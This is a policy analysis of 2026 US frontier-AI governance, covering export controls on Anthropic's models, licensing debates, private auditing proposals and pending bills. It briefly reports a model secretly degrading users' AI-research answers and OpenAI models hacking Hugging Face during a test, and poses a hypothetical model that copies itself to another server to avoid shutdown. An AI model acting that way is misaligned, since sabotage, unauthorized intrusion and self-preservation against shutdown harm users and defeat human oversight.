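Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening, although the rule was about foreigners. If officials knew that Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans, the letter was in practice an order to recall the product.

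The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies two legal grounds in the letter, one of which is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Under the act, several departments are supposed to identify such technologies together, through a process that includes public notice and comment. The Commerce Department did not seek public comment before sending the letter and did not at first disclose its reasons, so outsiders couldn't tell what review other agencies had given the letter.

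The other ground is a rule against helping military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for invoking it, but found no precedent for using it to require a license for every foreigner worldwide. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

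The most doubtful step was treating the use of a model over the internet as an export. Fable 5 runs on servers that Anthropic controls, and customers receive only its answers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's export bureau advised companies that letting customers use cloud software remotely is not an export if the company doesn't hand over the underlying technology or source code. The House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many legislators thought the bureau lacked that power.

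On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. The partners included American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed off the market even though it had stricter safeguards. Officials evidently trusted users they knew more than they trusted Anthropic's safeguards. They lifted the controls on June 30, eighteen days after imposing them.

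The controls ended quickly, before any court had decided whether they were legal, so companies have to assume that the department could send another such letter.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

Anthropic had bad relations with the administration, but Lee (2026) argued in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that OpenAI's experience showed officials had not singled Anthropic out. On June 26, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to release the model to everyone that day.

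OpenAI agreed to the delay at officials' request, without a letter or public order. The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for wide release on July 8, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* from the Center for American Progress. The delay lasted 12 days, well short of the 90-day reviews that had worried the industry in May.

The delay to GPT-5.6 shows that officials were willing to hold back a company they got along with, but not that they treated OpenAI and Anthropic equally. OpenAI previewed its model to the government before launch and lost less than two weeks, while Anthropic had to withdraw a product its customers were already using. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, believes OpenAI cooperated partly because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI said it was taking a short-term step while it worked with officials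 on a repeatable process for future releases.

That process was supposed to come from Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed ten days before Lutnick's letter. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing. The administration reportedly finished the order's "voluntary framework" for frontier models in early August but did not publish it. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in Lawfare which models it covers, who may read it, and whether companies that follow it can share models with foreign governments.

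In the Center for American Progress article, which he also wrote, Conner warned that an administration could secretly give one party's national committee early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other. He gave no evidence that this had happened. But Loesel, writing from the free-market right, had similarly warned that a president could demand political favors for approving a model. A published framework would make such favoritism easier to detect and help companies plan their releases.

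Conner was in one respect more sympathetic to the administration than some free-market critics were. He conceded that its action against Mythos might have been legitimate, and he wanted Congress to consider giving presidents clear power to restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and judicial review.

### Ball's "Leviathan Waking"

On June 16, Ball responded to the export controls in *Leviathan Waking*, published in Hyperdimensional. He imagined an America with a large drug industry but no Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company warns that its new cancer drug is lethal if the dose is slightly too high, so the government offers drugmakers a voluntary safety review. The company skips the review and sells the drug, a few patients end up in the hospital, and the government bans it indefinitely. Within weeks, the country goes from almost no drug regulation to an extremely strict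 and unpredictable form of it.

The story applies most clearly to procedure. The real FDA can reject a drug only for reasons set out in law and must explain its decision in writing, and companies can challenge that decision through appeals and in court. Lutnick's department did not publicly explain what was wrong with Fable 5 or what Anthropic would have to do to get it back on the market. Ball wanted Congress to pass a law restraining both the industry and the government, with technical specialists standing between politicians and companies. He said he wasn't asking for an "FDA for AI".

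The comparison fits less well when it comes to harm. Ball's imaginary patients were in the hospital, whereas officials had disclosed no attack using Fable 5 and acted on what the model might allow someone to do. But a bad drug mainly hurts the people who take it, while a model that helps hackers can hurt people who have never used it, so a government has more reason to act early than Ball's story suggests.

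Ball blamed both sides. The administration had given Anthropic every reason to think it could release the model. In April David Sacks had praised OpenAI for making GPT-5.5 widely available, although he considered it about as capable as Mythos. Then Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement and set up a testing program that would not exist until July. But Ball also thought Anthropic was naive to rely on these signals while it was fighting the Pentagon in court and supporting Democratic candidates. He wrote that many people in Washington saw the rapid release of Mythos as a private company building a weapon and acting against the government.

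Ball also distinguished between decisions politicians make fairly well and decisions they make badly. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it secretly worsened the model's answers to some questions about AI research. Users were outraged, and the company soon reversed itself. Ball thought ordinary politics could handle such a case, because anyone can see that secretly sabotaging a customer's work is unfair. But judging the danger of a particular way around a model's safeguards takes technical knowledge and time. White House officials had little of either and already disliked the company.

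### The lines conservatives had drawn

Ball had always accepted some government action against well-defined threats, including cyberattacks. He objected less to officials' concern about Fable 5 than to how they acted on it. He wrote that he "can't pretend to be mad" about labs needing the government's approval in practice, since he had predicted it. Lutnick's letter went well beyond the voluntary tests Ball and Frazier had proposed in May, because it blocked a model that was already on sale.

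The Pentagon's threats crossed Ball's line more plainly. In March he said that threatening Anthropic's existence over a contract was "not how America should work", according to TBPN Digest. He thought the government should use the Defense Production Act to get priority access to computing power in an emergency, a use close to one he had written into the AI Action Plan, but not to seize AI companies or win arguments with them. He preferred oversight modeled on banking, in which regulators supervise the company instead of approving each product. Hegseth's ultimatum was not supervision of that kind, and the June controls targeted two particular products.

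Ball's criticism of Anthropic deserves some caution because he joined OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, three weeks after his essay. But he had sided with Anthropic against the Pentagon in March, which someone trying to please OpenAI would have had little reason to do.

The Foundation for American Innovation also supported Anthropic in court. In March, the foundation's general counsel, Tim Hwang, filed its *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). He acknowledged that the Pentagon's power over supply chains "deserves serious respect" but objected that Congress had set conditions for using it. Ball and the Institute for Progress joined the brief. Hammond did not sign it individually, but he runs the foundation's AI program.

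FAI's position in court fits its 2025 request for closer monitoring of the labs, which did not include a power to punish a supplier for its contract terms. FAI later posted Ball's essay *Leviathan Waking* on its site.

Hammond's earlier proposals do not fit easily with a simple objection to the June controls. In 2023 he wanted the largest training runs to take place only in secure government facilities, and licensing only for systems that pose measurable risks to human life. A model that can attack hospitals might well qualify, and by that standard the government was entitled to restrict Mythos. But Hammond had imagined an agency with known thresholds and advance notice, not a private letter with a ninety-minute deadline. By 2024 he was asking only for testing and disclosure, and blocking a finished model goes further than either.

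Free-market groups had an easier choice, since they had never asked for special powers over AI labs. They could support Anthropic without taking a view on when AGI will arrive. The Cato Institute joined a brief supporting the company, and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's foundation filed its own. In *Watchdog Group Files Brief Slamming Federal Actions Against Anthropic* (2026), the group described the designation as the start of a government-wide boycott.

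The America First Policy Institute sided with the Pentagon. Joel Thayer, who had called for clear but fairly mild rules on AI companies, filed a brief supporting the government. The brief mainly argued that private companies should not dictate the terms of war to the United States government, according to O’Neill (2026) in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*. After the September ruling, Eastman (2026) wrote in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* that the judges had affirmed Hegseth's central point that the military need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with its operations.

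This is a strong argument for letting the Pentagon buy from someone else, especially if AI will soon matter as much in war as people who expect AGI believe. An elected government can't easily let a company's directors decide which lawful operations its forces may carry out. The argument is weaker for the supply chain label, because the Pentagon could have ended the contract without the label. It doesn't support the June controls, which stopped ordinary customers from using a product the government wasn't buying.

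The populists who had urged Trump in May to test and approve powerful models had more reason to welcome those controls. But they had asked the government to test models and then decide, whereas Lutnick acted after a private company reported a problem. Sacks had feared that a later administration might make voluntary reviews compulsory. Ten days after the order, Trump's own Commerce Department took two models off the market under export law, which the order had not changed.

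## Private auditors and transparency rules as an alternative to licensing

More than a year before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, Ball proposed a way to oversee AI labs without giving officials that kind of control over their products. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that the government license private inspectors instead of AI models. Labs could still sell their models without being inspected, but passing an inspection would protect them from some lawsuits.

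### How the private system would work

Ball published the plan in April 2025, shortly before he joined the White House. It has five main parts:

1. Congress or a state legislature creates a commission, which licenses private bodies that have technical skill and are independent of the industry.
2. Each private body publishes standards for safety and security. A developer that wants certification chooses a body, which then audits it once a year.
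3. A certified developer gains a "safe harbor" from tort suits (claims for injury or lost property) over customers' misuse of its models.
4. The safe harbor does not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent behavior, and the private body can withdraw it from a developer that breaks the standards.
5. The commission regularly audits the private bodies. It can revoke the license of one that behaves negligently, for example by ignoring a client's violations.

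The commission would include officials such as the director of NIST, along with members chosen by Congress and the president. It could investigate the private bodies and the labs but would have no broad power to write rules. Ball wanted it to license several bodies so that they would compete on cost and try different methods. One might specialize in models that anyone can download, and another in start-ups that build AI agents.

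He had several reasons for avoiding a central regulator besides his fear that threatened professions would capture it. Government agencies adopt new technology slowly, and he thought overseeing AI would require using AI. Congress also tends to underfund agencies even when both parties support their work, as it had done with the bureau that enforces export controls. Labs would also share sensitive safety information more readily with a neutral private body than with a regulator that might use it against them.

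Ball also did not want to leave standard-setting to ordinary lawsuits, in which judges and juries with no expertise in AI would write the first standards. He noted that only about half the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% in the federal program for vaccine injuries. He also compared AI to the telephone network, pointing out that people who lose money to a phone scam can't sue the phone company. The comparison is imperfect, because a phone company carries whatever its customers say, while a lab can train its model to refuse a request. Ball partly allowed for this by insisting that labs bear some of the cost of preventing misuse.

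### One attack, with and without certification

Suppose a customer uses a lab's model to break into a hospital chain's computers, and the attack costs the chain $40 million. The police catch the customer, who has no money, so the chain sues the lab.

If the lab is uncertified, the chain can argue that the lab was negligent because its safeguards were too weak. With a one-in-four chance of losing the full amount, the lab faces an expected loss of $10 million plus legal fees. It can't know in advance which safeguards a jury would consider adequate. Most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so other labs might not learn much from the outcome either.

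If the lab is certified, the hospital chain's ordinary negligence claim fails. The chain would have to show something worse, for example that the lab knew about the weakness and hid it from its auditor. Otherwise it must rely on its own insurance or absorb the loss. The public is supposed to benefit because the auditor made the lab strengthen its safeguards beforehand, which should prevent some attacks. But the chain never agreed to give up its negligence claim in exchange for those safeguards, and Ball's plan has no fund to compensate it.

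Ball was willing to limit the protection. Lawmakers could, for example, offer labs full protection only for incidents that cause less than $500 million in property damage, and weaker protection or none above that amount. With none, a certified lab whose model helped cause an attack that did $600 million in property damage would face the same lawsuit as an uncertified one.

Certification also wouldn't protect a lab from claims under civil rights, consumer protection or environmental law, or over accidents on its premises. It wouldn't protect the lab if its own use of its models caused harm, so OpenAI could have held a certificate in July 2026 and still faced a suit from Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models hacked during a test.

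### Whether certifiers would stay strict

Labs would choose their own certifiers, so a certifier could attract business by being lenient. Credit-rating agencies had a similar incentive before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. The agencies competed and had government recognition, much as Ball's certifiers would.

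Ball's main safeguard is that when the commission revokes a certifier's license, all of the certifier's clients lose their safe harbor. If Companies A and B share a certifier that loses its license after B's badly supervised model causes a disaster, A loses its safe harbor too, so A has a reason to avoid a certifier known for being lax. Ball called this a blunt instrument and expected the commission to use it only for serious misconduct.

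Revoking a certifier's license may be too blunt a penalty to use. If one certifier covered three of the five leading labs, revocation would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, and officials might look for an excuse to avoid it. The threat to Company A also depends on whether A would lose protection for past misuse or only for future misuse, which Ball left open. If only for future misuse, A could move to another certifier and lose little.

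Lawmakers could also make each certifier post a large bond that it would forfeit for serious negligence, so that a lax certifier would lose more than future fees. They could require certifiers to publish their test methods and results. Ball himself suggested making certifiers' staff sell their shares in AI companies, barring people who had recently worked in the industry from certifiers' boards, and limiting the share of former industry employees on staff. But the stricter these rules are, the harder it will be for certifiers to hire people who understand frontier models.

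The market for certifying frontier labs would also be very small. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on another plan for private assessors, pointed out that with roughly five frontier labs, government assessment could be faster and more independent. A certifier with only one or two such clients could hardly afford to lose one. Ball's case for competition is stronger for the many smaller companies that build on frontier models, but those companies are not the main source of the dangers he had in mind.

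### Secret systems and weak deterrents

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, liked Ball's general approach but doubted that it would work for the most powerful systems. In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht wrote that a lab that believes it is about to release something that will transform the world may not care much about being sued afterwards, and could leave the private system. He conceded that such cases are a small share of the plausible outcomes, but thought they accounted for much of the risk of catastrophe.

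If the government might someday have to stop a release, it needs its own experts, and they would have to study many of the same models as the private bodies. Leicht could accept some duplication but worried more that once private bodies were handling the immediate problems, politicians would see little reason to pay for public expertise. CAISI's small budget suggests that politicians are sometimes reluctant to fund this expertise even without private competitors.

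Secrecy also complicates private auditing. Officials could exempt models important to national security, but favored labs would then escape audits that their competitors still faced. Or officials could require auditors to meet expensive security standards. Leicht preferred this option, but it would keep out new auditors and, in practice, let the government decide which auditors stay in business.

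He also objected that the plan depends on a liability system that Ball himself considered bad. If lawsuits are unpredictable and ruinous, labs will join the private system mainly to escape them, so joining is less voluntary than it looks. Legislators would also have less reason to fix the liability system, because it would be pushing labs into the private system. But if lawsuits rarely succeed, the safe harbor gives labs little reason to join.

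The threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent to catastrophe, whatever the law provides. A company can't pay more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to work harder to prevent a disaster a hundred times worse than one that would bankrupt it.

*The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits* criticizes voluntary systems in general, arguing that competition will wear down any standard that labs are free to reject. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said in *Dialogue with Dean Ball on his Private Governance Proposal* that Ball's plan had many appealing properties, but he published their exchange without reaching a conclusion.

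### Regulating companies instead of models

An auditor who examines only finished products will miss much of what happens inside a lab. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that rules should apply to large AI developers as companies and not to particular models. Insurance regulators similarly supervise insurers as well as approving their policies.

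They also distrusted the computation thresholds in SB 1047 and Biden's order. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in September 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Models like it improve when they use more computation on each answer, which a threshold for training computation does not count.

Even measuring training computation is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan asked whether a lab should count failed training runs, or the computation used to generate artificial training data. A model that keeps learning after release might never finish training. If one AI system designs a better successor that takes less computation to train, the successor could fall below the threshold that covered the original. Officials could answer each of these questions, but states might answer them differently, and labs would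 have an incentive to stay just under the threshold.

A company's spending is easier to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested regulating firms whose annual spending on AI research or computing exceeds a set amount, and they expected five to ten American firms to be at the frontier. A regulator could then look at everything such a firm does, including how it protects its training methods and whether an employee could sabotage its safety systems. The proposal's main aim, for now, was to help the public and the government understand the risks before dangerous abilities become obvious.

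The spending test can miss a small company that builds something dangerous cheaply. A biology model that helps design viruses might cost a tiny fraction of what a frontier lab spends. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal leaves out narrow, specialized systems, so it would need other measures, such as the DNA screening that Ball supports.

### Ball's draft transparency law

A transparency rule requires a company to disclose its practices without prescribing them. Ball drafted one for Congress, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*. It would apply mainly to developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over the previous 36 months.

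These companies would have to publish a safety and security framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks and which results would make them stop training or releasing a model. Ball defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that escapes human control. The framework would also have to cover models used only inside the company, which partly addresses the worry about secret systems. Companies could withhold sensitive details if they explained why and kept a complete copy for five years.

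A second document would describe how a model is supposed to behave and whose instructions it follows when instructions conflict. Developers with at least 25 million monthly American users would have to publish it if minors might use their products. Anyone offering a language model designed mainly for children would also have to publish it.

The Federal Trade Commission could sue or fine companies that failed to publish these documents. For three years, states could not impose new duties on developers in four areas, including discrimination by algorithms and required disclosures.

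Under Ball's draft, a lab could comply with a framework that set very lax limits. Customers, journalists and competitors could see that the limits were lax, but nobody could order the lab to tighten them. Ball accepted this because he thought the technology was too new for detailed rules.

Ball's draft law would also have Congress declare that tort law is better suited than "static regulations or licensure" to governing AI. That seems inconsistent with the private governance paper, which concluded that tort law is ill-suited to frontier development. The two positions are compatible if Ball ranks private certification first, lawsuits second and licensing last. But the draft law offers no safe harbor, so labs would still face the uncertainty that the earlier paper warned about.

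### From voluntary certification to required audits

California considered both ideas in 2025. SB 813, a bill by Democratic state senator Jerry McNerney, would have let approved private bodies certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection in injury suits. Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper, backed the bill. It did not pass that year, and California instead enacted SB 53, which requires disclosure but no outside audit. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, in state and foreign laws, that frontier developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

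After Mythos, Congress began to consider requiring outside checks. The Great American AI Act, Obernolte and Trahan's draft of June 2026, would have made developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue publish safety frameworks, according to ArcaMax. A lab that spent billions on a secret project but sold nothing would fall outside that revenue test but would still meet Ball's spending test. As Ball had proposed, the government would have licensed the auditors. Section 112 of the draft required a license for independent verification organizations, private bodies that check AI developers against a standard (Digital Policy Alert's *House of Representatives members released discussion draft*, 2026).

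The draft also contained a program of voluntary federal testing. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the draft was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) he judged it harmful on balance unless its sponsors fixed its three-year limit on state laws. The sponsors narrowed the limit and introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act on July 23. Bullock then called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction" in *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements that Lori Trahan's office published.

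The July bill would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits and report serious incidents to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. Hammond endorsed it as "light-touch with dynamic, third-party oversight where the risks are greatest". Leicht, who had criticized Ball's voluntary plan, also supported the bill, partly because auditors would see how labs use their models internally. Some of the other praise came from groups with a stake in the idea. Fathom promotes independent verification, and AVERI, Brundage's institute, exists to develop AI auditing.

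Ball's position was also changing. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, a May 2026 essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he wrote that he was skeptical of existential risk and opposed both pauses or bans on AI development and taxes or regulations meant to protect jobs from a threat nobody could yet see. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, asked him in the comments why he doubted existential risk. Ball replied that researchers had made more progress than expected on getting AI to behave as intended. He also expected companies to guard their data from one another, so no single AI would know everything. He made an exception for biology, where he thought an AI might plausibly design a weapon capable of wiping out humanity.

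Readers disagreed about the modest regulation they thought Ball favored. One complained that it would help companies like Anthropic by making it harder to offer cheaper, freely available models. Another doubted that any government or quasi-governmental body could do much before a disaster forced it to act.

Ball and Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, also wrote in the New York Times that "Congress should mandate audits of A.I. developers' safety claims and processes". They wanted independent experts to conduct the audits under government oversight. Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat*, a hostile commentary that quotes their article, called the proposal regulatory capture on Anthropic's behalf. But if the mandate covered only companies spending a billion dollars on research, few start-ups would have to pay for an auditor.

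Most importantly, labs could no longer decline audits. In 2025 Ball wanted to reward labs for accepting them and let labs compare the private system with ordinary liability. A mandate addresses Leicht's worry about labs that opt out, and the threat of lawsuits is no longer needed to make them participate. But it also removes the market test that Ball had considered one of the plan's attractions.

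### The bills before Congress in December 2026

Three bills on frontier AI were before Congress by early December. As Hashim and colleagues explain, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much they rely on private verifiers.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (D) | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) | Reps. Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) |
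| Who checks the models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standard, but the government can block a dangerous model | Approval for each advanced model | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block an unacceptably dangerous one |

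The revised FRONTIER Act is closest to Ball's 2025 plan, though his plan gave officials no power to block a model. The MONITOR Act also uses private verifiers, but as part of a licensing system. Having a private company do the testing gives a lab little extra freedom if the lab still can't release its model without approval.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require a set level of human oversight, so CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Ball opposes pauses, so he seems very unlikely to support that. The bill's liability rule is closer to his thinking. It would hold developers responsible when their models harm outsiders through actions nobody intended, and Ball's safe harbor did not cover such harms because it applied only to misuse by customers. Most of the bill would take effect after 18 months,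 but the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

Conservatives have mostly supported the version with private auditors. House Republicans Obernolte, Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana sponsored the July bill. Franklin said it focused on "only the handful of companies" at the frontier, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of the three has formally joined Trahan's revision, which leaves stronger state laws in place. Hammond endorsed the bill before the revision and praised it partly for setting a single federal standard.

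Some on the right wanted to keep the state laws. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the June draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed its limits on the states. Maloy is the only Republican backing any of the three bills in the table. Her support shows that a Republican can accept direct government testing, but it is not evidence of a wider faction.

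### How much government a private system needs

The White House has been trying a voluntary version of private auditing. On September 29, 2026, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) signed a voluntary safety accord. In early December they agreed that each company would hire an outside auditor by the end of the month. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the accord has no penalties for missing the deadline. The companies also set January dates for standards on controlling AI, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They may therefore hire their auditors before agreeing on some of what the auditors should check.

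Someone has to decide who is qualified to audit a frontier lab and punish auditors who ignore problems. If the companies do this, audits will be only as independent as the companies want. The government could do it instead, but it would need staff who know enough about frontier models to recognize a bad audit. Ball's private system would reduce the government's work, but officials would still need much of the expertise he doubted they could acquire.

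The government's overseers would also need some independence from the president. In November, the Associated Press found that staff at CAISI, which the administration had renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were informally reporting to a White House office (PBS News' *AP sources*, 2026). Ball's commission would include presidential appointees such as the director of NIST. A president who disliked a lab could press these appointees to investigate the lab's certifier, and the certifier might drop the lab to avoid trouble.

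Under the voluntary plan of 2025, losing a certificate would do limited damage to a lab. The lab would become easier to sue, but it could keep selling its models while it looked for another certifier. Anthropic had no such option with Fable 5 in June 2026. Compulsory audits would give officials more to threaten a lab with, and under the MONITOR Act officials could keep the lab's next model off the market.

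## Whether national-security measures are safety regulation, and whether the position is consistent

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to take two finished AI models off the market, something many conservatives had feared AI safety laws would allow. The administration justified the action on national-security grounds. The table compares this action with five other measures.

| Measure | What triggers action | Harm shown or predicted | Whom it binds | Can officials stop a release? | Can a court review it? |
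|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Training above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 on mainly biological data | Predicted | Developers, and owners of very large computing clusters | No | Yes, a company could have challenged the reporting duties |
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Training above 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million | Predicted, though the main fines required harm or an imminent threat | Developers, and operators of large clusters | Yes, if the state attorney general persuaded a judge | Yes, a judge would have made the decision |
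| Chip export controls | A chip's performance, its destination and who will use it | Predicted | Chip sellers and their foreign customers | No, but they can block a chip sale | Only on narrow grounds |
| Lab security partnerships (2026) | A company's agreement to take part | Predicted | Companies that accept the terms | No | There is little to review except the terms |
| Executive Order 14409 (2026) | A classified level of cyber ability | Predicted | Formally, nobody | Not under the order | The order gives companies no rights to enforce |
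| June 2026 model controls | A private letter from the commerce secretary | Predicted | Anthropic | Yes, within hours | Only on narrow grounds, and no court ruled before they ended |

None of the six measures would require officials to show that a model had already hurt someone. The security measures therefore rest on predictions as much as the safety rules do, although two of them formally allow companies to refuse.

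SB 1047 and the June controls are the two measures that could keep a model from the public. A cabinet secretary needed only a letter to impose the June controls, whereas the attorney general would have had to sue to enforce SB 1047. According to the bill's text in AGORA, a developer could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of a disaster such as a mass-casualty attack. If a violation caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, the first fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, which would be $20 million for a model that took $200 million of computing. The court could also have awarded damages.

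Export law also limits how a company can challenge such a letter. The U.S. Code exempts the department's export functions from the usual requirements for public comment and court review of agency decisions, so challengers generally have to argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers under the statute. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds some merit in the statutory argument, because people who use a model online never receive its weights or code. The department could reply that a rival can distill the model from its answers, but the department's rules do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though programmers can reconstruct source code from the program.

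Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's export bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

### One model under two systems

Suppose a lab finishes training a model called Heron in July, using 3 × 10^26 operations, and plans to release it on September 1. In the lab's tests, Heron breaks into simulated company networks and gives a beginner useful help with a dangerous pathogen. A few times, it also copies itself to another server after learning that the testers plan to shut it down.

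Under Biden's order, the lab would have to report all of this, because Heron exceeds the order's computation threshold. Until the government wrote its own testing guidance, the order required companies to include any test results they had on biological weapons, software flaws, influence campaigns and self-replication (Federal Register, 2023). The lab would also have to describe its training plans and how it protected the weights. Officials would know a good deal about Heron, but they could not use the reporting rules to delay it, and it would go on sale on September 1.

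Under the 2026 system, the amount of computation doesn't matter. The lab asks the NSA whether Heron exceeds the agency's secret threshold for cyber ability, and the agency decides it does. The lab gives the government access on August 1 for the full 30 days, so trusted partners receive Heron on August 31. If they have exclusive access for two weeks, the public gets it on September 14. The lab could refuse to take part, but its executives would remember what happened to Anthropic.

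The White House's order does not address the pathogen or Heron's attempts to copy itself. CAISI might test for the biological danger under its own agreement with the lab, which is also voluntary.

Small changes to Heron would reverse some of these results. If the lab had trained it with only 5 × 10^25 operations, Biden's order would not have covered it, but the NSA's test still would. If Heron were mediocre at hacking but still copied itself, Biden's order would have required a report, but the 2026 order would not apply. If it were a cheaper model that anyone could download, it might not be reviewed at all. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported such an exemption in August, but the framework is secret, so outsiders can't check its terms.

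Under Biden's system, officials would have learned about more kinds of danger and had less power to act. But the export law that the Commerce Department used in June dates from 2018, so Biden's officials could have tried to use it too. The main change since 2023 is that an administration has been willing to use it this way.

### Safety regulation under another name

The Center for American Progress argues that the steps together amount to a licensing system, although no single step created one. Officials now set the standard for a model, choose who gets it early and decide when the public may have it. In the group's view, the two main kinds of regulation in Biden's order, on AI companies and on cloud companies, were small by comparison.

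Mowshowitz had supported Biden's order and SB 1047, and he preferred Trump's order to no order. But he called the order licensing in practice, and thought anyone who read it as suspiciously as opponents had read SB 1047 would be appalled by the power it gives the president over the labs. The free-market R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* calls the June letter "the mandatory preclearance regime that order disclaimed". People who want much more oversight of AI and those who want almost none describe the system in nearly the same words, so the description is probably more than a partisan complaint.

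The administration answers that it works with companies instead of commanding them. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a fact sheet on the June order, contrasts this partnership with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" and cites the order's clause disclaiming any licensing requirement. Supporters such as Larry Ward also liked the order because labs could decline to participate.

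That is a fair account of the order's text, but not of what happened ten days later. Even the voluntary part may not stay voluntary. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that once most companies join such a program, it tends to become the standard of care expected of a responsible company. A lab that skipped the review could then look negligent.

David Sacks defended the June controls by saying that Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety" (quoted in Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). If officials restricted a consumer product because its maker neglected safety, they were regulating safety, whichever law they used.

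Chip controls and lab security differ from safety regulation because they are meant to keep technology away from an adversary, and the reasons for them would be the same if every American model were perfectly safe to use. The charge that safety regulation has been relabeled as national security does fit the June controls, and it fits Executive Order 14409 to the extent that labs are afraid to decline.

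### What the security label leaves out

The Congressional Research Service describes a shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from cyberattacks. The shift matters most for loss of control, because the NSA's test measures whether a model can carry out an attack, not whether it would start one on its own.

A review shortly before release can also come too late. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July did so during a test inside the company. SB 1047 would have required safeguards before training began. It also covered disasters caused by a model acting with little human supervision, if a person who did the same thing would have committed a serious crime.

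The administration has paid some attention to loss of control. Trump's June memorandum on national security requires the AI systems that defense and intelligence agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Outside those agencies, the main federal response has been the September accord with six companies, which focuses on independent audits and "robust internal controls". Its commitments are only "morally binding", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

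The security measures also don't cover most harm to consumers. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to hurt himself doesn't threaten a computer network or help a foreign army. A conservative can reasonably leave such cases to the states and the courts. That position is harder to reconcile with support for Trump's task force against state AI laws, because his order did not exempt child-safety laws from the task force's lawsuits.

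### Four defenses of the position

Even if some of these measures regulate safety, a conservative could consistently support them and oppose other safety rules, provided some principle separates the two.

One such principle is that even a minimal government must protect its citizens from foreign attack. Stolen model weights and advanced chips could make China's attacks more dangerous. So a person who wants a minimal government can support lab security and chip controls.

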